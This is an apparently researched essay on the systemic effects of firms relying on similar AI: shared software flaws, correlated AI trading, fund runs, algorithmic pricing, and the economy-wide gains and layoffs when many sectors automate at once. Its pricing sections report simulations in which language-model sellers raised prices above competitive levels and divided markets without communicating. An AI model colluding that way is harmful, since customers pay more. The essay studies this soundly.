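Sharing a component exposes everyone to the same flaw, but one repair can then protect everyone. Suppose each of 1,000 firms has one serious hidden flaw, and attackers and defenders are equally likely to find any flaw first. On average, attackers will get into 500 firms, whether the firms all use the same component or each has its own. With separate components the actual number will be close to 500, but with a shared one it will be either zero or 1,000.

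But firms that share a component have only one flaw to find, and they can pool their efforts. If that raises the defenders' chance of finding it first to 90%, the expected number of victims falls from 500 to 100. Even if harm grows with the square of the number of victims, sharing is better as long as attackers find the flaw first less than a quarter of the time.

Firms may not pool their efforts, though, because each benefits from repairs that others pay for. Attackers also have more reason to study a component that would let them into 1,000 firms. Adrian and colleagues likewise cite limited private incentives as a reason for governments to get involved. Volunteers do much of the work on open-source software, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

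A repair also protects only the firms that install it. Once it is public, attackers can study it to learn what the flaw was, so firms that delay may be in more danger than before. But installing repairs quickly is also risky. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2026) warned in June that if too many critical repairs arrive at once, financial institutions may have to choose between remaining exposed and testing the repairs less thoroughly, which could cause outages. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 showed how much damage a faulty update to shared security software can do. If many firms rush to repair the same component, they could therefore reduce a security risk but suffer outages at the same time.

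How a flaw came to be shared also affects the chance that one repair can fix it everywhere. The maintainers of a library can correct it once for all users, and a company that hosts a model can do the same for its customers. But if AI has written similar mistakes into the private code of a thousand firms, there is no common component to correct, so each firm has to find and fix its own version. The mistake won't appear on any public list of known flaws, but an attacker who knows the pattern can search for it across all the firms.

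AI can make the separate repairs cheaper. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, automated systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source software and repaired 11 of them without human help. Ghanem puts the average cost at about $152 per task. Anthropic reports that in the three weeks after it released a tool for checking private code, businesses and other users repaired more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, many more than open-source maintainers had repaired by then. Businesses were faster partly because they were correcting their own code and did not have to wait for a volunteer. However, if the same model wrote the code, it may overlook some of its own mistakes.

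## Markets where competitors rely on similar AI

Similar AI can cause harm in a market even if every user gets a sensible answer, because competitors' decisions affect one another. If a thousand investment funds sell the same share on one morning, each sale lowers the price for the rest, and funds that sell when prices fall then sell more. Similarly, a landlord's best rent depends on what the building across the street charges. By contrast, a hospital and a bank that use the same faulty model don't make each other's problems worse. Similar AI can also help a market, because traders who agree on what something is worth move its price to that value sooner.

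### Traders who agree

Ross and colleagues, who worked out how much of AI traders' behaviour fails to average out, also tested whether more capable models trade more alike. They gave seven language models 64 market scenarios, which varied in the gap between the asset's price and its true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged the answers. For each model, they then fitted a straight line that predicted the size of its orders from the gap between price and value, and recorded the difference between its actual and predicted orders. If the line predicts that a model will buy ten shares when the price is $20 too low, but the model buys fourteen in one such scenario, the difference is four.

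Among the 21 possible pairs of the seven models, the remainders were more strongly correlated in pairs with higher average capability. This held when capability was measured by either of two general tests, neither of them about finance. Whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference. The shared part of the remainders had a variance of 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model, so averaging any number of such models would work no better than averaging about two independent ones.

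This is thin evidence for a general rule. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model can affect many of them, and an ordinary significance test would overstate how much information the pairs provide. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies. Any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company, too few to rule out an effect of sharing a developer. Random variation could also produce part of the trend. If weaker models answer less consistently, the noise left after averaging five answers lowers their correlation with every other model, even if their underlying strategies are just as similar. The remainder is also not all error, since it includes any sensible reaction to analysts' views or recent prices.

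Ross and colleagues then built a simulated market with a single asset, whose value rose from 100 to 120 a third of the way through 100 rounds and fell to 90 after another third. In each run, one family of language model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random, and the price moved in proportion to the balance of buy and sell orders. The price stayed closer to the asset's value as the researchers replaced more of the random traders with language models. With language models alone, the average gap between price and value was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet had the best general test scores of the three but placed the smallest orders for a given gap, so prices in its market took longer to correct.

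In a further experiment, every trader received the same eight pieces of market commentary each round. When the comments were vague and pointed in different directions, all three models still priced the asset better than random traders did. When the comments all claimed that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high, pricing errors grew with the share of traders that were language models, reaching five to seven times the level in a market of random traders. For example, when the value jumped to 120 and the price was still near 100, a model that marked the value down by a quarter valued the asset at 90 and sold when it should have bought. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% with the vague comments to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet with the misleading ones.

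The misleading commentary told the traders to use a lower estimate, so the experiment tests how readily models follow a false source more than how a panic starts. It also can't separate the effects of a shared model from those of shared information, because each run used only one model family. Ten different models might have done just as badly if all ten had followed the commentary. Ross and colleagues ran each condition with commentary only three times, and each condition without it only five times. Their market also had no well-informed outsiders, who in a real market could have profited by buying what the models wrongly sold.

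### Investors who run and investors who disagree

Other simulations found much less uniform behaviour among language models. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* and the longer working paper *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) studied investors who must decide whether to take their money out of a mutual fund early. The fund has invested in a project that has not yet matured, so it has to sell assets at a loss to pay those who leave, and less remains for those who stay. If the project is bad enough, the fund fails whatever the investors do, and all of them should leave. If it is good enough, the fund survives even if everyone leaves, so nobody has a reason to. In between, each investor does best by doing what the others do.

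Some of the simulated investors were Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error. Each algorithm estimates what each action pays, usually chooses the one with the higher estimate, and updates that estimate based on the result. When the project carried no risk of default, these investors all learned to leave if its quality was below a certain threshold and stay if it was above. When there was a risk of default, they all left even when the fund was sound and staying would have paid more.

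The reason is a flaw in learning called the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Suppose that leaving always pays 1, while staying pays 1.5 nine times in ten and nothing the tenth time, when there is a default. Staying therefore pays 1.35 on average. If an algorithm starts with that estimate and moves it 30% of the way towards each new result, a single default lowers it to 0.945. The algorithm then leaves, and rarely sees the good results that would correct its mistake. A hiring model that gets no evidence about the people it rejects has the same problem. The same learning rule in the same conditions led each of these algorithms to the same mistake, so they could fail together even without a common supplier.

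The language models reasoned about average payoffs instead of learning from experience, and the risk of default hardly affected their choices. They all left weak funds and stayed in strong ones. For funds in the middle range they split, even though they were identical investors with the same instructions. In the models' written reasoning, Anand and colleagues found that some predicted the others would stay and some predicted they would leave. Both predictions are consistent with economic theory, which does not identify a unique outcome in this range.

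The split disappeared when each language model received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's condition. Different information can lead investors to agree because an investor with an inaccurate estimate has reason to think that others have inaccurate ones too, and that they will leave. The models then left whenever their estimate was below a threshold close to the one that theory predicts. The Q-learning investors did not become more consistent when given inaccurate estimates, and some kept leaving when everyone would have done better by staying.

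These findings are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues. The traders in the simulated market had a figure for the asset's value, which gave them all reason to act in the same direction. The fund's investors had no such guide in the middle range, and agreed once they got one. Language models therefore seem to act alike when their information favours one action, whether or not the information is true, and to differ when it favours none. There are exceptions. For example, nearly all the models asked to name a tree named an oak. Perhaps models learn from their training text to favour a particular tree, but not a particular belief about whether other investors will withdraw their money.

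The two teams also measured different things. Ross and colleagues correlated averages of five answers, which hides much of the variation between answers, while Anand and colleagues counted individual decisions. Suppose two models each leave a weak fund 80% of the time and a strong one 20% of the time. Their averages over many answers would be perfectly correlated, yet two investors who each asked a different model once about the same fund would make opposite choices 32% of the time. In a real market, this variation would offer some protection against everyone leaving at once. Many businesses would consider it an improvement if their model gave the same answer every time, but a firm that set its model to do so would lose that protection.

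### What banks and funds are exposed to

Banks and asset managers increasingly use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management, according to *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026). The ECB research draws on surveys, evidence from banks and investment funds, and other studies, EconoTimes reports. The benefits it identifies include better assessment of borrowers, detection of suspicious activity and faster research for asset managers. It also found that different uses of AI share risks, including unreliable models, cyberattacks and dependence on outside providers.

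Portfolio management is the use of AI closest to the trading experiments, but knowing that two funds use AI for it isn't enough to tell whether they would sell at the same time. One fund may use a language model to summarise company reports for a human manager, while another lets an algorithm place orders. To measure the risk of funds selling together, a regulator would need to give their actual systems the same news and compare the orders.

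Lenders can also lose money if AI harms their borrowers' businesses. Weistroffer uses a new indicator to identify companies that stand to gain or lose from AI, and finds that a substantial proportion do, mostly in information technology and finance. This suggests that loans to separate businesses could go bad for the same reason, for instance if AI replaced a service they all sell. The proportion doesn't measure expected losses, because some of these companies may prosper.

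Lending to the companies that build AI is a more direct exposure. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) finds that these companies are taking on more debt and that their valuations depend on very ambitious earnings expectations. Circular financing makes demand for their products hard to judge. For example, a chip maker might invest in an AI developer that spends the money on the chip maker's products, and an outsider can't easily tell how many the developer would have bought otherwise.

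The review concludes that a fall in AI-related assets would do little direct harm to euro area banks but could reach them through their close links with investment funds and other non-bank institutions. Australia's central bank gave a similar warning in October, according to Xinhua's *Australia's central bank warns AI boom carries financial stability risks* (2026). The bank noted that AI companies increasingly borrow through separate legal entities that don't appear on their balance sheets, which could hide how much any one lender could lose. If AI earned less than investors expected, shares, bonds and private loans that seem to diversify a portfolio could lose value together.

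A fund's troubles in July 2026 illustrate the difference between owning similar AI assets and using similar AI. Shares in many AI-related companies fell by 30% or more within two weeks. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes a fund that had reportedly grown to about $45 billion and borrowed heavily to bet on such companies. When its lenders demanded more collateral, it had to sell all its publicly traded shares at a discount, and its assets fell to about $10 billion. Human managers had chosen the positions, so the episode is evidence about crowded, leveraged investments in AI, not about trading models that make similar decisions.

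Nobody seems to have publicly traced a market crash or a run to investors' use of similar AI models, but older algorithms provide partial precedents. In August 2007, several American funds that picked shares with similar statistical methods suffered large losses within days. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo suggested that one or more funds had sold quickly, pushing down the prices of shares the others held. Ross and colleagues cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated traders with similar rules briefly erased nearly $1 trillion of market value. American regulators found that one large automated sell order set off the crash, so similar reactions by other traders would have amplified it rather than started it.

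Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic trading based on machine learning makes up 60% to 70% of share trading volume in the United States and other major markets. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that the danger is small, because one would be hard to confirm. Firms keep their trading models secret, and good traders of any kind would sell on the same bad news. Even with every order from a bad day, an investigator who didn't know which model produced which order would struggle to tell whether firms acted alike because their models were similar or because they had similar information.

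### How software can soften competition between sellers

When competing sellers use similar AI systems, the main worry is that the systems will all keep prices high, more than that they will all make a mistake. Prices that move together are weak evidence that this is happening, because a change in costs can also move them together. Competing petrol stations, for example, all raise their prices when crude oil becomes more expensive. The evidence has to come from the size of the margin, which is the difference between price and cost.

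Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. If both sold at cost, each would sell 12,000 litres a day. A station's daily sales fall by 2,000 litres for every cent per litre it adds as margin and rise by 1,000 for every cent its rival adds. If each sets the most profitable margin it can, given the other's, both settle at 4 cents and earn €320 a day. If both charged a margin of 6 cents, each would earn €360. But either could then cut its margin to 4.5 cents, take customers from the other and earn €405, as long as the other stayed at 6.

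Whether the higher margin lasts depends on how fast the rival reacts. If the rival checks prices once a week, the station that undercuts it gains €315 before the rival responds. A price war at 4 cents costs each station €40 a day, so undercutting is profitable unless the war lasts about eight days or more. If the rival's software reacts within an hour, the gain is less than €2, and a price war of little more than an hour cancels it. Fast software can thus remove the reward for cutting prices without any agreement between the stations.

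A shared vendor can weaken competition more directly. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) compares this to a hub-and-spoke cartel, in which competitors coordinate through a third party instead of with one another. If both stations in the example gave the same vendor control over their prices, it could set both margins at 6 cents with no need for threats. A vendor that only supplies information may also weaken competition. For example, a landlord with empty flats might lower the rent for fear that the building across the street is about to do the same. If the vendor's private data showed that the other building was nearly full, the landlord would no longer have that reason to lower the rent.

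Pooling data doesn't always raise prices. It can show a landlord that a rival has many empty flats and is likely to cut its rents, or help the landlord notice falling demand sooner. The effect depends on what the software does with the data and on whether it is designed to increase each client's own profit or their combined profit.

Separate algorithms can also learn to keep prices high without a common vendor or any exchange of messages. In a 2020 experiment, Calvano and colleagues had Q-learning algorithms set prices against one another in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while and then returned to the higher level, much as in the petrol station example. This coordination benefits all the sellers at their customers' expense. Anand and colleagues contrast it with the behavior of their fund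 investors, who also coordinated but ended up worse off.

Clark and Ershov note that theoretical studies disagree about whether pricing algorithms soften or intensify competition, and that different combinations of algorithms produce different results. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between language models, the stability of high prices depends on when sellers can change prices and what they can observe. The paper also cites evidence that automated repricing is widespread on Amazon's marketplace, where much of the competition is therefore between programs.

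### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. German law requires stations to publish their prices, which gave the researchers detailed data and the software complete information on rivals' prices.

Nobody had published a list of the stations that used the software, so Assad and colleagues looked for sudden changes in how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to changes in crude oil prices and in local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

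Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. For example, a station might adopt it because it expects business to improve. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that a brand's headquarters often helps its stations pay for new technology. They estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average. Stations with no local competitor saw no increase, which suggests that better predictions of demand were not the only cause.

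In places with two or three stations, margins rose only where every station had adopted the software, and there they were almost 40% higher than in places where none had. If the software simply made its owner better at setting prices, a station that adopted it alone should also have gained. The result fits the reasoning about reaction times. A fast station can undercut a slow one and keep the extra customers for days, so high margins last only if both are fast.

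The stations' behaviour supports the same conclusion. Where all had adopted, a station became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Customers therefore had less chance to take advantage of a cut before competitors matched it, so the station that made it had less to gain.

The study could not identify which software each station used. High margins could have come from competing stations using the same vendor's program or from two programs that learned separately, and Clark and Ershov say that the distinction matters for regulation. They suggest a census of pricing software to determine which programs stations use. The method also assumes that a brand's decision to support the software affected margins only through the software. If brands changed their pricing policies at the same time, some of the increase may be due to those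 changes. Even so, the contrast between partial and full adoption is better evidence of an effect on competition than an average rise in margins would be.

### Rents and the RealPage case

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to owners of large apartment buildings. The US Justice Department sued the company, alleging that the software used private information from competing landlords to set rents, and that some of its features limited price cuts or kept competitors' rents in line. RealPage also held meetings at which rival property managers shared sensitive information. Because the case combined a common vendor, pooled data and contact between rival managers, it doesn't show what effect any one of these would have had alone.

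In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim studied American apartments between 2005 and 2019. Landlords with pricing software raised rents more in good times and lowered them more in bad times than other landlords in the same market, which suggests that the software helped them follow demand. But adopters' rents were also higher where more landlords had adopted the software. A model in which adopters maximised their joint profit fitted the rents better than one in which each maximised its own. Calder-Wang and Kim put the extra cost to renters at about $25 a month per apartment for some 4.2 million apartments. That figure depends on their assumptions about demand and landlords' costs, and is much less direct evidence than the comparison of petrol stations.

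The legal cases have mostly ended in settlements. In November 2025, RealPage agreed to a deal with the Justice Department that required no damages and no admission of wrongdoing, as Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press. A judge signed off on it in May 2026, according to Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. The terms in the department's announcement restrict each way the software could link landlords:

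- It may not use competitors' private data when it calculates a rent.
- RealPage may train the underlying models on private data only if the data are at least 12 months old.
- The models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state.
- RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' rents.

A court-appointed monitor checks that RealPage complies with the settlement, which the law firm Reed Smith notes was to last seven years, with a possible early end after four. Competing landlords can still use the same software, so the settlement limits how shared data connects them much more than how a common vendor does. If similar programs can learn from public rents alone to avoid price wars, these terms may not stop them.

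Renters had brought separate lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. A federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026), which cites a 15 October filing. The settlements cover people who rented apartments in buildings licensed to use RealPage's rent-pricing software between October 2018 and November 2025. The settling defendants denied wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right, according to the official settlement site, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* (Angeion Group). The payments therefore can't be used to estimate how much the software raised rents.

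In July, a judge ruled that the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia could still seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords, but not damages on behalf of residents whom the private settlements covered, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. None of these settlements establishes whether a landlord breaks the law merely by using the same software as a competitor. Clark and Ershov point out that competition law in most countries looks for communication between firms. Algorithms that learn separately to keep prices high may do so without any such communication.

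### Language models as sellers

A business can now automate its prices with a general-purpose language model instead of specialised software. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing sellers in a simulated market. In each round, each model received past prices and its own sales and profits, then set a new price and wrote notes for its next turn. The instructions didn't mention collusion and the sellers couldn't exchange messages, but prices rose above the competitive level.

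Small changes to the instructions had a large effect on prices. One version asked the model to maximise long-run profit and avoid anything that would undermine it. Another also pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually brings more sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were higher with the first. The models' notes and further tests suggested that concern about starting a price war was part of the reason. A software company that gives all its clients the same standard instructions could therefore unintentionally influence prices in many unrelated markets with one sentence.

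Later work has found that sellers can avoid competing without matching prices. *Institutional AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which language models ran firms that could each produce several goods. The models had a memory of earlier rounds but no direct communication, and their firms divided the market by specialising in different goods. A regulator who looked only for similar prices could miss this, because firms that sell different things have few prices to compare.

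Anand and colleagues also found that language models don't need repeated experience to coordinate. The models playing investors acted alike in a single round once they had private information about the fund. This doesn't imply that language models would charge high prices the first time they met, because leaving a fund differs from setting a price, and a seller that cuts its price in a single round risks no later price war.

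These pricing experiments took place in simulated markets, and the models in the earliest ones are now several generations old. Real sellers face new competitors, customers who search for bargains and managers who override the software. The German evidence on actual prices is stronger, but it involves older, specialised programs. No study seems to have shown language models raising prices in a real market.

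Sellers could also benefit when buyers use similar AI. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso (2026), in which an online platform and its sellers separately learned strategies that exploited biases in customers' AI shopping agents. If agents built on one model all preferred the first product in a list, for example, a seller who discovered this could profit from every customer who used them. Human shoppers have biases too, but these vary more from person to person, so a single trick works on fewer shoppers.

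## What changes when many sectors advance together

Shared models spread new abilities as well as faults. When a developer releases a better model, insurers, law firms, hospitals and software companies can all start using it in the same week, though they may take years to benefit much from it. When many sectors gain AI capability over the same period, the total gain can be larger or smaller than the sum of what each would have added alone. People who lose their jobs may also find that the employers they would normally turn to are cutting staff.

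### What one sector's progress is worth

Economists usually start from a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. It holds that a small productivity gain in one sector raises total output in proportion to that sector's sales:

Growth in total output = (sector's sales / GDP) × growth in the sector's productivity

If steelmakers sell $40 billion of steel in an economy with a GDP of $1,000 billion, a 1% rise in their productivity lets them make the same steel with $0.4 billion less in labour and materials, which other producers can then use. Total output rises by about 0.04%, whether the steel goes to carmakers or to households. If several sectors each make a small gain, the effects add up, so their combined effect is the same whether the gains come together or separately.

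The theorem assumes that markets are efficient. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) proves that, in its model, the theorem generally fails if borrowing is costly in even one sector. A shock to a sector can then have a larger or smaller effect than its sales would imply, depending on how much debt firms carry.

Even in an efficient economy, Hulten's theorem is only an approximation for large changes. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) compares Walmart with electricity production, which each had sales of roughly 4% of American GDP. Losing half the country's electricity would plainly be worse than losing half of Walmart, although the theorem implies that equal shocks to the two should do equal damage.

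The difference comes from the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily buyers or producers replace one good or input with another when relative costs change. If the elasticity is below 1, the goods are complements, and when one becomes scarce, its price rises so much that people spend a larger share of their money on it. If it is above 1, the goods are substitutes, and people spend a smaller share on the scarce one. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced world output by 0.61% when these changes in spending are included, compared with 0.23% under Hulten's theorem.

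### Doubling productivity in one sector or in two

A small example shows when joint progress brings a bonus. Two sectors of equal size sell only to consumers, and workers can't move between them. If A₁ and A₂ are the sectors' productivity relative to the start, and θ is the elasticity of substitution between their products, total output relative to the start is

Y = [½A₁^((θ − 1)/θ) + ½A₂^((θ − 1)/θ)]^(θ/(θ − 1))

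With an elasticity of substitution of θ = 0.5, the inner exponent is −1, so doubling productivity in one sector raises output from 1 to 1/(¼ + ½), or about 1.33. Doubling productivity in both sectors doubles output, whatever the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Gain if one sector doubles | Gain if both double | Log gain from one, counted twice | Log gain from both | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 100% | 0.575 | 0.693 | 0.118 |
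| 1 | 41% | 100% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 2 | 46% | 100% | 0.753 | 0.693 | −0.060 |

The table uses logarithms because percentage gains compound. Two successive gains of 41% roughly double output, which is an increase of 100% rather than 82%. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the last column shows how much more the sectors gain by advancing together than separately.

Suppose two goods each account for half of spending, and the output of one doubles, followed by the other. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, the first doubling raises total output by 33% and the second by 50%. After the first doubling, consumers have plenty of one good and want more of the other, so the lagging sector's share of spending rises from 50% to 67% and progress there raises total output more. If the elasticity is 2, consumers shift their spending towards the improved good. The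 lagging sector's share falls to 41%, and the second doubling adds only 37%.

The products of different sectors seem to be mostly complements. Baqaee and Farhi cite several studies that put the elasticities of substitution between inputs from different sectors well below 1 over periods of a few years. Within a sector, however, one firm's product can usually replace another's. Joint progress in health care, construction and software should therefore bring a larger gain than the sum of the gains from progress in each alone, but ten competing law firms that advance together should not produce this extra gain. The first law firm to use a good model may gain partly by taking clients from the others, and it loses that advantage once they all have the model.

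The bonus also depends on whether workers can move between sectors. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, doubling productivity in one sector raises output by 33% if workers can't move. If they can move freely, some leave for the lagging sector and output rises by 37%. The bonus from joint progress then falls by half, to 0.060.

Under the same formula, failures in two complementary sectors reduce total output less when they coincide than when they happen on different days, which partly offsets the concern about simultaneous failures. If productivity halves for a day in one of the two sectors, the economy loses a third of that day's output. If each sector has such a failure, the economy loses two thirds of a day's output in total when the failures fall on different days, but only half when they fall on the same day. For example, a surgical ward that can't get its test results loses little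 more if its booking system also fails. The worst day is still worse when failures coincide, and the formula leaves out shortages of repair crews and emergency credit, which could reverse the result.

### Bottlenecks

In the draft paper *Past Automation and Future A.I*, the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) apply this reasoning to AI. They treat production as a set of tasks, each of which people or machines can do. They assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks, which makes every task a weak link. Scarce tasks limit output however abundant the others become.

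They ask what would happen if machines could do some tasks in unlimited quantities while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP and σ is the elasticity between tasks, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Share of the economy automated without limit | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly the share of software) | up 0.9% | up 2% |
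| One third (a rough figure for cognitive work) | up 19% | up 50% |
| Two thirds | up 60% | 3 times as high |
| 95% | 3.6 times as high | 20 times as high |

With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, unlimited automation of the first third of the economy raises output by less than a fifth. Automating the second third raises it by a further 35%, because doing so removes constraints that held back the first. Progress in many sectors is therefore worth much more than the same progress in a few, and the largest gains come from automating the last tasks.

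Jones and Tonetti cite the history of computers as evidence for the low elasticity. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have grown. They also cite estimates of the elasticity between machines and workers that range from about 0.3 to 0.7. These estimates come from machines that could do far fewer kinds of work than AI may soon do. The results are very sensitive to the elasticity. At 0.75, automating the cognitive third of the economy would more than triple output.

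A second exercise models a feedback loop in which new ideas improve machines, better machines automate more tasks, and automation speeds up the search for ideas. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than under constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030. Incomes in the model then become infinite around 2060, provided that machines can eventually do every task.

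The historical part of this work rests on weak data. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over in each period. Those estimates imply that machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation proceeded at half the estimated pace, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

Other critics think the model is too cautious about the future. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, expects automation to come sooner than Jones considers, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the wider dispute largely to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. Future growth depends heavily on whether people will still be doing some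 essential tasks in a few decades. Jones and Tonetti's examples include rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. If robots could do both by 2040, few weak links would be left to slow growth.

Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, since damage to one link can do great harm. A criminal using AI to disable the payment system wouldn't need AI to be as capable in any other sector.

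### Where displaced workers can go

In the two-sector example where workers move freely, doubling productivity in one sector reduces its share of jobs from 50% to 41% if the elasticity is 0.5. The other sector hires the workers who leave. If productivity doubles in both sectors, nobody has to move, because people can afford and do buy twice as much of everything. This hopeful account assumes that AI makes workers more productive without replacing them, and that spending keeps up with output.

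If AI replaces workers, they will have a much harder time finding new jobs when many sectors cut staff at once. Suppose there are ten sectors, each with 100,000 workers and 2,000 openings a month that displaced workers could fill. If one sector lays off a tenth of its staff, 10,000 people can apply for 18,000 openings a month in the other nine. If all ten do so in the same month, 100,000 people compete for at most 20,000 openings, and probably fewer, since employers that are laying people off seldom hire many. If the sectors made the same cuts a few months apart, each group could find work before the next one started looking.

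Shared models can also make it harder for displaced workers to find the same job in another sector, an effect that sectoral statistics don't show. A bookkeeper who loses her job at a hospital would normally look for the same work at a construction firm or a school. If all three can buy software that keeps the books, she has to change occupation as well as employer.

Past recessions give some idea of what this could cost workers. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used social security records from 1974 to 2008 to track American men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. The men were under 50 and had been in their jobs for at least three years, according to NBER's *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss* (2012). Over the 20 years after being laid off, those who lost their jobs when unemployment was below 6% lost an average of 1.4 years' worth of their earlier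 earnings, with later losses discounted at 5% a year. Those laid off when it was above 8% lost 2.8 years' worth.

Huckfeldt offers an explanation for these losses. Workers who changed occupation after losing a job initially lost more than twice as much in earnings as workers who stayed in the same one. In his model, employers become more selective in recessions, so unemployed people look for jobs that require less skill.

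A recession is an imperfect guide to simultaneous automation. In a recession, output and incomes fall, and employers cut jobs that many of them will later need again. Automation should raise output, so there would be more income to hire or compensate people. But the old jobs might never return, and more people would have to change occupation, the group for whom Huckfeldt finds the largest losses. The laid-off men in the study also had years of experience with one employer, whereas the clearest signs of AI's effect so far are among people starting their careers.

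Cheaper output can create job openings if customers buy much more of it. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a job market in which AI workers start competing with people. The AI workers fill vacancies without having to search for them, and they displace people even when they cost the same to employ. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points if customers hardly respond to lower prices, and by almost nothing if they respond strongly. AI ends up doing about a third of the work in both cases. New kinds of work could also employ people, as they did after earlier waves of automation, but the simulation doesn't include them.

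### Layoffs that reduce other firms' sales

Workers are also customers, so layoffs at one firm can reduce sales at others. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows how this can lead firms to automate more than is good for their own profits, even if they all foresee this.

Suppose ten identical firms pay each worker $100 a day, and AI can do the same job for $30. A dismissed worker replaces 30% of her lost pay through another job or benefits, and she spends half her income on these firms' products. Each layoff therefore saves a firm $70 and costs the ten firms a combined $35 in sales. But the firm that made the layoff loses only a tenth of those sales, or $3.50.

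Installing the AI also costs money, rising steadily from nothing for the easiest job to $100 a day for the hardest. Each firm does best to automate every job that costs less than $66.50 a day to convert, which is 66.5% of them. If the firms could decide jointly, they would stop at 35%, and their extra profit from automation would be $6.13 a day for every job they started with, instead of $1.16. A firm that held back on its own would give up savings and still lose sales because of the others' layoffs.

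In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, firms automate more than is best for them collectively, because each bears only part of the sales lost when displaced workers spend less. This excess grows with the number of competitors and disappears for a monopolist, who bears the whole loss. More productive AI increases it, since each firm hopes to take customers from the others and none succeeds when all of them automate. Of the policies considered, only a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that other firms lose, eliminates the excess. Retraining reduces it by helping displaced workers replace their income.

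Their model has a single sector, but it implies that the problem grows when sectors advance together. A dismissed insurance clerk may spend only 3% of her income on insurance. If only insurers automate, laying her off saves them $70 a day and loses them about $2 a day in sales. The loss reaches $35 only if the firms that automate together sell half of what she buys. Simultaneous layoffs would also make it harder for her to replace her lost pay.

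In an older theory, the big push, the same link between wages and sales leads to the opposite conclusion. A factory that raises its workers' incomes creates customers for other factories, so investments that would lose money one at a time can all be profitable if firms make them together. Adopting AI in many sectors at once could therefore support or weaken demand, depending on whether it raises or lowers workers' earnings.

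There are several replies to the pessimistic version:

- Owners spend money too. The basic model assumes that they buy nothing from the sector, and the gap narrows when Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this.
- Prices fall. The model measures sales in money, and its creators acknowledge that this understates how much more people can consume when goods become cheaper.
- Central banks can cut interest rates when spending falls across the economy, which the model leaves out.

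*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) quantifies a similar gap in demand. For each dollar of income that AI earns for its owners, lost pay among exposed workers subtracts 2.5 cents from demand, while spending by owners and other workers adds about 2.1 cents, offsetting 86% of the loss. Even if AI earned its owners 10% of GDP, the shortfall would be less than 0.04% of GDP. The paper presents this as a calculation about small changes, not an estimate of what AI has done, so it offers little evidence about a sudden wave of layoffs across many sectors.

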